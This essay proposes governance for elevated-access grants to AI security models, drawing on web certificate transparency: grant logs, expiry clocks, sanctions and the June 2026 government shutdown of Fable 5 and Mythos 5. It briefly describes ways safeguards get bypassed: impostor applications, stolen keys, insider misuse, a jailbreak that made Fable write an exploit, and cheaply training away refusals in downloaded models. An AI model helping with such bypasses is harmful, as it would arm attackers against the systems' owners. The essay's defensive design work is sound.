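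With a log, the developer would record the grant and send an alert to the address in Alder's CREST record. Alder's staff would see a Red Team grant on an AWS account they didn't recognize and object. If the grant took effect three days after it was logged, they could stop it before the criminal sent any requests. The extra three days would be tolerable for Red Team applications, which Anthropic aims to decide in two weeks. But it aims to decide Defense Access applications in two days, so the same wait would more than double the time. For that lower tier, it would make more sense to start access at once and rely on the alert.

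Developers should add a domain check before a log, because it would cost less and stop more impostors. The developer could ask the applicant to put a code in the DNS entry for Alder's official domain, as CAs do, and the impostor would fail immediately. But CAs had such checks too, and CrossCert's staff overrode Symantec's filter anyway. A domain check also wouldn't stop an intruder who controls Alder's DNS, or an Alder employee who applies without permission. A log is still worth having for cases where the first check fails or someone skips it.

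### An insider with a valid grant

Now suppose Alder's own grant is genuine. A tester named in the firm's application, working on a company laptop, uses the model to break into a former client's network. Every field in Alder's entry is correct. The server finds the entry, confirms that it hasn't expired and relaxes the blocks. Neither Alder nor any cosigner sees anything unusual in the log, during the attack or after it.

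Certificate logs work better because the entry for a bad certificate includes the victim's name. A grant covers thousands of requests, and its entry doesn't list the systems those requests might target. For the same reason, a log of grants wouldn't expose a thief who stole Alder's login.

A closer equivalent would log every test, name the system being tested and notify its owner. This would help owners a lot, but it has two serious problems. First, companies often hide red-team exercises from their own security staff to see whether they notice, so the notification would have to go to the right person. Second, a dishonest tester would not log the attack. The server could block attacks on unlogged systems only if it could identify the target of each request, and often it can't.

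Activity monitoring would still be the main defense against insiders.

### Software, AI models and messages

Other fields have copied Certificate Transparency, and their experience suggests what would go wrong with a log of elevated grants. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) describes Sigstore, a project that followed the 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds. A programmer releasing a new version of some software creates a temporary signing key and logs in with an ordinary online account. Sigstore's own CA certifies that the key belongs to that account. The programmer then signs the software, and a public log called Rekor records the details.

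Meiklejohn and colleagues propose the same for AI models that anyone can download, and they have released software for it. They describe a danger similar to the impostor's attack on Alder. On Hugging Face, the largest public library of AI models, attackers have uploaded models under names that make them look like the work of well-known organizations. Researchers also found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens, which could have let an attacker upload models through the real owners' accounts.

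A log would let the owner see a signature that nobody in its organization had made, and it would show every downloader the same version. It wouldn't block the upload, and as with certificates, the owner would have to check the log to find the signature.

Few publishers sign their software when signing is optional. Hugging Face lets publishers sign their uploads with an older method, but fewer than 2% of its models use it, according to two studies that Meiklejohn and colleagues cite. PyPI, the main library of Python software, also offered optional signatures. Few publishers used them, nobody could verify many of the ones that existed, and PyPI dropped the feature. Maven Central, the equivalent for Java, requires a signature on everything it publishes. These figures only cover signing, and the share of users who check a signature before running the software is probably lower.

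The developer should therefore have to log every grant, and software should do the checking, so that the log doesn't depend on anyone's goodwill.

Messaging apps have gone further in this direction. When someone sends an encrypted message, the app's servers supply the recipient's public key, and a hacked server or dishonest operator could supply an eavesdropper's key instead. Under key transparency, the service commits to a single directory of keys and can't show different versions to different people. The recipient's phone can check that the directory lists the right key, and the sender's phone can check that it received the same one. WhatsApp and Apple's iMessage have both offered versions of this since 2023. Nobody has to read a log, but many people will never use these checks, because Apple's users have to turn the feature on and WhatsApp runs its check when a user opens a contact's encryption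 screen.

Key transparency logs also have to hide their entries, because a messaging company can't publish a list of all its users' phone numbers. A grant log could use the same method to hide its own entries.

### Should the names be public?

A public list of approved organizations would show criminals, who already hunt for AI keys, whose logins are worth stealing. The risk would be greatest for small firms with Red Team Access, which have a powerful tool and may protect it badly. OpenAI's approved organizations also include law enforcement bodies, which may have good reasons to keep quiet about the tools they use.

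But many members publish their own names. Cycode, which sells software security tools, announced that it had joined Anthropic's program. Mondoo, another security company, did the same in Münch's post *Mondoo Accepted into Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program*. Secure.com gathered the public announcements into a report and found members in seven branches of the security business, mostly those that find and fix flaws. Secure.com warns that its list shows only who chose to announce.

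These companies want the publicity. SecurityBrief connected one such announcement to pressure on security vendors to show that AI makes their results more accurate. In a post, Secure.com calls its acceptance "an independent verification of how we operate". That is too generous, because Anthropic checks an applicant's identity and evidence but relies on the applicant's word for much of the rest. Secure.com later acknowledges that acceptance doesn't prove its product is better than anyone else's. A log that showed the tier and the kind of evidence behind each grant would let customers judge such claims.

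Some members have announced their membership, but publishing a full list could still be unsafe for the others, who may have a reason for staying silent. An attacker can already find the security vendors on their own websites, so a full list would mainly add members such as a regional power company or a four-person testing firm, whose names most need hiding.

| | Public log | Log for regulators only | Log that shows an entry only to the organization it names |
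|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonated firm | Can search for its name | Must hope the regulator asks | Gets its own entries |
| Other developers | Can see lost grants | See nothing | See nothing unless the applicant shares its entry |
| Customers of security firms | Can check a firm's claim | Can't check | Can ask the firm for proof |
| Attackers | Get a list of targets | Get nothing unless they breach the regulator | Get totals at most |
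| Main weakness | Exposes quiet members | The reader doesn't know which grants are false | Misses a grant under a similar name |

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) supports the regulators' version of the log. It proposes that bodies such as national AI safety institutes, rather than developers, should administer access to AI, and that every use of the most capable systems should be traceable to an accountable party. A regulator could look for patterns that a single firm can't see, such as ten applications from the same address. It would also have legal powers that other readers of the log lack.

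A regulator would be unlikely to catch the impostor, however. If it read "Alder Security, Red Team Access" in the log, it would have no more reason for doubt than the developer had. It would have to call the firm to check, and an automatic alert to the firm would make that call unnecessary. It is also unclear which country's regulator would get to read the log, and some governments hold grants themselves. A regulator would be valuable as a second reader, but if it were the only reader, the impersonated firm would be no better protected than it is now.

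### Hiding an entry and still committing to it

Anthropic already runs something close to the private version, for a different purpose. When Claude finds a security flaw in open-source software, Anthropic publishes only the date and a hash of the full report, so the details stay private until the software's maintainers can fix the flaw. Once it has told the maintainers, it adds the severity. After the disclosure period ends, it normally publishes the report, and anyone can recalculate the hash to confirm that Anthropic didn't change the report. It never removes a hash, even when it withdraws the finding.

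The same method would need two changes for grants. A report on a software flaw contains pages of detail that nobody could guess, but the details of a grant are easy to guess. With 10,000 security firms, three tiers, eight platforms and 365 possible dates, there are 87.6 million combinations, and a laptop could hash all of them in minutes and see which ones matched the log. The developer would therefore have to add a long random number to each entry before hashing it and give that number only to the organization named in the entry.

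The other change would let Alder find grants it doesn't know about, which it can't do by searching a list of hashes. In key transparency, the service calculates a user's position in the directory from their phone number. The calculation requires a secret key that only the service has, but others can verify the result. The developer could do the same with Alder's domain. Alder would prove that it controls the domain by adding a code to its DNS, and the developer would then tell it the position and prove that it was the right one. Alder's software could then watch that position. A criminal who wanted to know whether Alder was a member couldn't work out where to look.

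This would fail if the impostor's grant were listed under the lookalike domain, because Alder's position would stay empty. In a public log, someone searching for "Alder" would find the grant. Listing grants under the company registration number as well as the domain would mostly fix this problem, provided the developer took the number from the official register rather than the form. It wouldn't help in countries without a reliable register, or if the impostor made up an organization.

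The developer could still publish totals by tier, platform and type of evidence. It should publish them monthly, because a new Specialized Access entry on the day a bank announced a partnership would identify the bank. Members that wanted publicity could reveal their entries, and customers could then check their claims against the hash. The developer would publish no organization's name without its consent, and Alder would still find out that somebody had applied in its name.

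## Expiry and withdrawal of elevated grants

An AI developer can end a grant by refusing the organization's next request, because it controls on its own servers whether to relax the safety blocks for each request. Browser makers lacked this control, since a revoked certificate kept working in each browser until that browser received notice of the revocation. Anthropic cut off the unauthorized users of Mythos Preview within 90 minutes of hearing about them.

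Mistakenly withdrawing a grant also does less damage than mistakenly revoking a certificate. When a website's certificate fails, visitors see a security warning instead of the site. An organization that loses its grant normally goes back to the safeguards everyone else has, so the model will still review its code and help it patch known flaws.

Withdrawing access can't undo earlier requests. A stolen certificate is useless once browsers reject it, but an exploit the model wrote still works after the developer closes the account. Unauthorized users had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks before Anthropic heard about them, so earlier detection would have helped far more than a faster cut-off.

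### Cloud platforms, missing records and downloaded models

Many organizations use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic decides which of their accounts have a grant, but withdrawing one may depend on the cloud company's systems. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) suggests this could cause a delay. Anthropic had switched off two models on a government order. When the order ended on June 30, Anthropic planned to restore Fable 5 on its own products the next day, but on the cloud platforms only "as quickly as possible". Withdrawing a grant is probably faster, because blocking one account is a smaller job than restoring a model for everyone. A developer could measure the delay by giving itself a test grant on each platform, withdrawing it and timing how long the elevated access lasts.

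When Anthropic doesn't keep a customer's data, it can refuse that customer's next request just as easily, but without a record of earlier requests it is less likely to learn that it should. If the owner of a hacked system accused the customer, Anthropic might have no record that could confirm the accusation or clear the customer.

Nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone can then run those models on their own computers, where no outside filter or monitor applies. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* adds that users can cheaply train away a downloaded model's habit of refusing. Anthropic and OpenAI don't hand out weights under their access programs, but withdrawing a grant achieves less when the organization can download another company's model. The UK's AI Security Institute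 estimated in mid-2026 that downloadable models were four to seven months behind the strongest models in cyber capabilities. An organization that loses its grant therefore falls roughly half a year behind, which matters a lot during a race to patch a new kind of flaw and much less at other times.

### Three clocks

Elevated grants need to expire because the AI developer might never learn that something is wrong, just as web certificates needed to expire because a browser might never learn that one had been revoked. The key that software uses to reach the model, the grant itself, and the evidence the developer relied on to approve the grant can all go out of date without anyone noticing.

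Anthropic's Defense Access keys last at most seven days, so a thief who copies one at a random moment can use it for three and a half days on average. The criminals in Anthropic's September report on misuse used one stolen key for about three weeks. A seven-day limit would have cut that to a week at most, unless they could steal the next key too. Even three and a half days is a long time for someone running many AI agents at once, so Anthropic has good reason to replace these keys with temporary credentials from December 15.

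Anthropic's help page gives no end date for a grant of elevated access, and neither do the terms that OpenAI attached to its application form in August. If a grant lasted one year and an organization stopped deserving it at a random moment, the developer would find out at renewal, about six months later on average and a year later at worst. With a 90-day grant, the average would fall to 45 days.

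The evidence behind a grant can already be old when the grant begins. A small testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a test report from the past 12 months, among other things, so the report could be almost two years old by the end of a one-year grant. The web had the same problem when CAs could reuse a domain check for up to 398 days and then issue a certificate valid for another 398 days.

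Each kind of evidence goes out of date in its own way:

- Staff leave. The same small firm needs at least two testers with recognized certifications. If both resign, the firm keeps its grant without the people who earned it. OpenAI's single sign-on rule would cut off the two testers but wouldn't reveal that the firm no longer qualifies.
- Owners change. WoSign bought StartCom and denied it when Mozilla asked. OpenAI requires an organization to report any important change to its application, but an organization with something to hide can keep quiet. Company registers often show a change of director or owner, at least in countries that keep good ones.
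- Accreditations lapse. This is the easiest change to catch, because Anthropic prefers links to public registries. Software could open the same links every week and alert a reviewer when a listing disappears.

A developer could therefore check each item as often as is practical. The intervals below are suggestions, and the averages assume that the problem starts at a random moment between two checks.

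| What can go out of date | Check or replace | Average time a problem lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Key | Every 7 days | 3.5 days |
| Accreditation | Every 7 days, by software | 3.5 days |
| List of approved staff | Every 30 days, confirmed by the organization | 15 days |
| Ownership | Every 30 days, from the company register | 15 days |
| Red Team or Specialized grant | Every 90 days, by a reviewer | 45 days |
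| Defense grant | Every year, by a reviewer | About 6 months |

Staff time is the main limit on how often a developer can review grants. A developer with 2,000 grants would have to review about eight every working day to cover them all once a year, or about 32 to cover them every 90 days. Anthropic already warns that Red Team decisions are running late because of high demand. If an organization applies for renewal on time, its old grant should continue until the developer decides. Otherwise a backlog at Anthropic would cut off defenders who had done nothing wrong.

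### Events that should trigger a check

If an organization is sold, lets its accreditation lapse or suffers a break-in, its access should be reviewed immediately, without waiting for the next scheduled review. A request to link another cloud account should also prompt a review, since SECOM's mistake came from approving a new connection without checking everything beneath it.

New model releases should also be a reason to recheck existing grants. Anthropic's tiers cover its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models from certain versions onward, so a grant can become more powerful when the company releases a new model. An organization that was a reasonable choice for last year's model might not be careful enough for this year's. Rechecking every organization before each release would be impractical, but the developer could recheck those in the two higher tiers before releasing a model that is much better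 at breaking into systems.

A long period without use is another good reason to withdraw a grant. If nobody has used it for 90 days, the developer can switch it off with little harm to the organization, and doing so keeps a thief from using an account that nobody is watching.

### A ladder of sanctions

Root programs have used many sanctions short of removing a CA. AI developers could adapt five steps.

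| Step | What the developer does | Closest case on the web | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report | Requires a written account of the cause and the fix, by a deadline | CAs' public reports on Bugzilla | A missing control that nobody exploited |
| Narrowing | Moves the organization to a lower tier, reduces its users or requires data retention | Mozilla's limit of the French government's CA to French domains | A stolen login, or work outside the tier |
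| Stop on new customers | Lets a service firm keep its current clients but add no others | Chrome's refusal of certificates logged after a cut-off | Late or incomplete reports |
| Dated cut-off | Ends all access on an announced day | The staged removal of Symantec | Broken promises without immediate danger |
| Removal | Refuses the next request | DigiNotar | Deliberate misuse, or a breach that nobody can confine |

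When an attack is under way, the developer should suspend access before investigating. The suspension isn't a punishment, and the developer can lift it the same day if the organization has a good explanation. The developer should then use the ladder to decide what to do next.

The companies' terms already allow most of these steps. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access, and OpenAI can impose extra requirements or limits as a condition of continued access. But neither company has published which step follows which kind of failure, so an organization tempted to hide a small problem can't know whether reporting it would lead to a week of paperwork or the loss of its grant.

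The steps would also have to come much faster than they do on the web. By Unmitigated Risk's count, the CAs that browsers eventually dropped had stayed trusted for a median of 3.2 years after their first recorded incident. A developer could allow ten days for an incident report and move the organization up one step for each missed deadline. That would address refusals to act on time, which did more than the original mistake to end browsers' trust in Entrust.

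The stop on new customers is the hardest step to enforce. Anthropic approves each managed service, but its published list of required information doesn't include the names of the firm's clients. If all of a firm's work runs through one account, Anthropic can't tell an old client from a new one. A firm should keep each client's work in a separate workspace, so the developer could block new workspaces while keeping existing ones open. A dishonest firm could still run a new client's work through an old client's workspace, though the sudden change of target might show up in the activity data.

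### A managed service during an attack

Suppose Rowan Response, an invented firm, helps 40 clients recover from computer break-ins and has approval under Defense Access to use Claude on their behalf. On Monday night, criminals lock the computers of one client, a hospital. Rowan's analysts use Claude to analyze the malware and find which machines it has reached. On Tuesday morning, Anthropic notices that someone has been using another Rowan login to try to break into a shipping company that isn't a client.

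Anthropic should refuse that login at once, which does the hospital no harm. How it treats the rest of Rowan depends on the records. If the login came from an unfamiliar network while its owner was busy at the hospital, someone probably stole it. In that case, Rowan should replace every credential and file a report while its analysts continue to work.

If the records point to a Rowan employee, Anthropic can't be sure the firm's other employees are innocent. It could suspend all of the firm's access except the hospital's workspace, limit that workspace to malware analysis, have a person watch the activity, and set the exception to end after three days. Rowan or the hospital would have to ask for more time. The remaining risk is small because malware analysis gives an attacker much less than a working exploit does.

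If Rowan's managers appear to be involved, Anthropic should withdraw the firm's elevated access, even during the attack. This would slow the hospital's malware analysis, but leaving a hostile firm inside its network would be worse. The hospital could bring in another approved firm, and its own staff would still have the ordinary models.

None of these choices would work well without preparation. Anthropic would need the hospital's contact details to warn it, and separate workspaces to keep one client's access running. The hospital would need a contract stating that the service could stop without notice, and preferably a second firm on call. Without these preparations, the hospital might learn of the withdrawal only when its analysts stop getting answers, and it might go to court. Alegeus won an order against DigiCert by arguing that revocation would hurt patients and consumers, and a hospital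 under attack would have a stronger case.

### The developer as judge

The company that decides on these sanctions also makes money from the organizations it would punish. It might only make a private call to a large bank with a big contract, but remove a four-person testing firm for the same violation. It can also have an incentive to be too harsh on competitors. OpenAI sells its own security products, and some of the firms that apply for its grants probably sell competing ones. Google has a similar conflict on the web, because it runs a CA and also judges other CAs.

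Organizations have little protection against a bad decision about their access. Anthropic lets a rejected applicant try again after seven days, but its help page describes no appeal for an organization that loses a grant. Both companies reserve sole discretion, and neither publishes a record of the grants it has narrowed or withdrawn. If withdrawals are rare, outsiders can't tell whether that is because approved organizations behave well or because the developers are lenient. With web certificates, anyone could compare DigiCert's late revocations with Entrust's and argue about whether root programs had treated the two fairly.

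The developers have good reasons for wanting discretion over when to withdraw access. Anthropic doesn't believe anyone can prevent every jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it relies on "thorough monitoring to quickly detect and shut down" the attacks that succeed. It has promised to start work on a fix for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity, and it is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. A hearing before each cut-off would defeat the purpose of responding quickly. Precise public thresholds would also tell attackers how much they could do before losing access, and the evidence may include a customer's private code.

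These arguments support acting fast and keeping some details secret, but they are much weaker reasons for never explaining a decision. In the same statement, Anthropic complained that the government had taken its models offline with a letter that gave no specific details, and it wanted a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". An approved organization could ask Anthropic for the same thing. The two cases differ, since the government's order affected hundreds of millions of people and a company can usually choose its customers. But with little effort, Anthropic could give a written reason within a few days and have someone outside sales and security review the decision. Each developer could also publish yearly totals of the grants it narrowed and withdrew, by tier and by cause.

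Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that could make its decisions more consistent. The scale would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what an attacker can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. The first two criteria would work for an incident at an approved organization, because they depend largely on the tier. A scale for organizations would also need to consider how many people had the access and how quickly the organization reported the problem.

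### Should developers share removals?

A firm that loses its grant with one developer can still apply to another, which may see no record of the withdrawal. Root programs, by contrast, read the same public reports about a CA, though each decides separately, as Chrome and Firefox did with Chunghwa Telecom.

The simplest solution requires no contact between developers. Each application form could ask whether another developer has ever narrowed or withdrawn the applicant's access, and why. OpenAI already treats false information on its form as a material breach, so a firm caught lying would lose its new grant. The form could also ask for permission to check the answer with the other developer.

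Direct sharing between developers raises a legal problem because American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, including agreements to refuse to deal with someone. Just Security's article reports that company lawyers are so cautious that researchers at different developers rarely work together on security. The head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, testified that its members had not even discussed how to counter distillation. Federal agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in late 2024, and an official opinion on a specific plan can take months. The article comes from people who helped develop a law on the subject and so have an interest in showing that the problem is serious, but the testimony supports them.

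On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down together and asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks. The same day, the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind said they agreed. Six days later, four subscribers sued the companies on behalf of paying customers nationwide, arguing that a joint slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). OpenAI's Sam Altman had said the companies didn't need to wait for a waiver before starting work.

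The subscribers object to an agreement between competitors, but not to a company slowing down on its own. The same distinction would be sensible for elevated grants. Anthropic and OpenAI would be acting independently if Anthropic withdrew a firm's access and OpenAI later made its own decision after hearing the facts. An agreement that neither will serve the firm would be the kind that antitrust lawyers worry about.

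Experts mostly think existing law can handle safety cooperation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collects antitrust specialists' answers to a question about coordinated slowdowns. Most opposed a formal exemption, and many wanted guidance from the agencies, such as a letter in which the Justice Department reviews a specific plan. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another warned that agencies have neither the authority nor the expertise to weigh safety against competition. The Chamber is a business lobby and doesn't name the people it quotes, but Senator Josh Hawley has also ruled out an exemption for the AI companies, and the administration has dismissed the idea, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

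Sharing information about withdrawn grants would require much less of developers than a joint slowdown, and a bipartisan U.S. Senate bill introduced in July would cover some of this sharing. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies exchange information about certain AI security risks, including AI that substantially helps someone develop or use an offensive cyber weapon, and some kinds of unauthorized access. A company that relied on the law would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and almost entirely for security. The bill does not protect "boycotting", so two developers could probably tell each other that a firm had misused its access, but they couldn't rely on the bill's protection to jointly deny it access.

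Another part of the bill would protect agreements that limit the use of AI, if the companies first notify the Justice Department. Lawyers might argue that this protection covers a joint refusal to serve a dangerous firm. But the notices would be secret, so the firm might never learn why both companies had turned it away.

Even with legal protection, developers should share facts and let each developer judge for itself. Because only a few developers make the strongest models, a shared blacklist could put a small testing firm out of business over one developer's mistake. Before sharing anything, the developer should show the firm what it plans to send, and it should include the firm's reply.

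### Who can sanction a developer?

Anthropic and OpenAI have no equivalent of the root programs that oversee certificate authorities. A customer can leave, and the owner of a hacked system can sue. The strongest sanction so far came from the US government in June 2026 and was unrelated to how Anthropic chose its approved organizations.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they connected, so it switched off both models for everyone.

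The two sides disagree about why. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the bypass could produce a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that weaker models could find them too. In its later tests, every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic still trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks a larger number of harmless coding requests.

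The government let a group of US organizations return to Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Approved organizations had lost the model for at least two weeks because of a bypass of safeguards on a different product. Browser makers caused a similar side effect when they dropped DigiNotar and broke websites whose owners had done nothing wrong. A dispute between the developer and a government can end an approved organization's access, which also affects anyone who relies on that organization, so a second developer's model is a better backup than a second product from the same company.

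It's also unclear whether the order was lawful. Rozenshtein thinks it probably relied on export control rules, which let Commerce impose a license requirement by letter, without public consultation. Officials had never used these rules to control access to an AI model. Using a model over the internet may not count as an export, and an essay published by the Harvard Law Review calls the rules "a strained fit". Ten days before the letter, the president had signed an executive order that set up voluntary reviews of new models and, as HSF Kramer (2026) notes, expressly created no licensing requirement.

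A government has one clear advantage over a root program in that it doesn't earn money from the developer's sales. But the US government also reviews Anthropic's applications for Specialized Access, so it would be judging some decisions it had helped to make. Commerce published no standard for the June order and reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other companies' models with comparable skills. Google at least publishes the policy it uses to judge CAs, even when it explains a particular decision badly.

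Rozenshtein wants Congress to set the standards and the procedure, and Anthropic has also asked for a law. Such a law could require the government to give written reasons and consider a partial withdrawal first. In June, that might have meant restricting Fable while the Glasswing partners kept Mythos, at least for staff whose nationality they could confirm.
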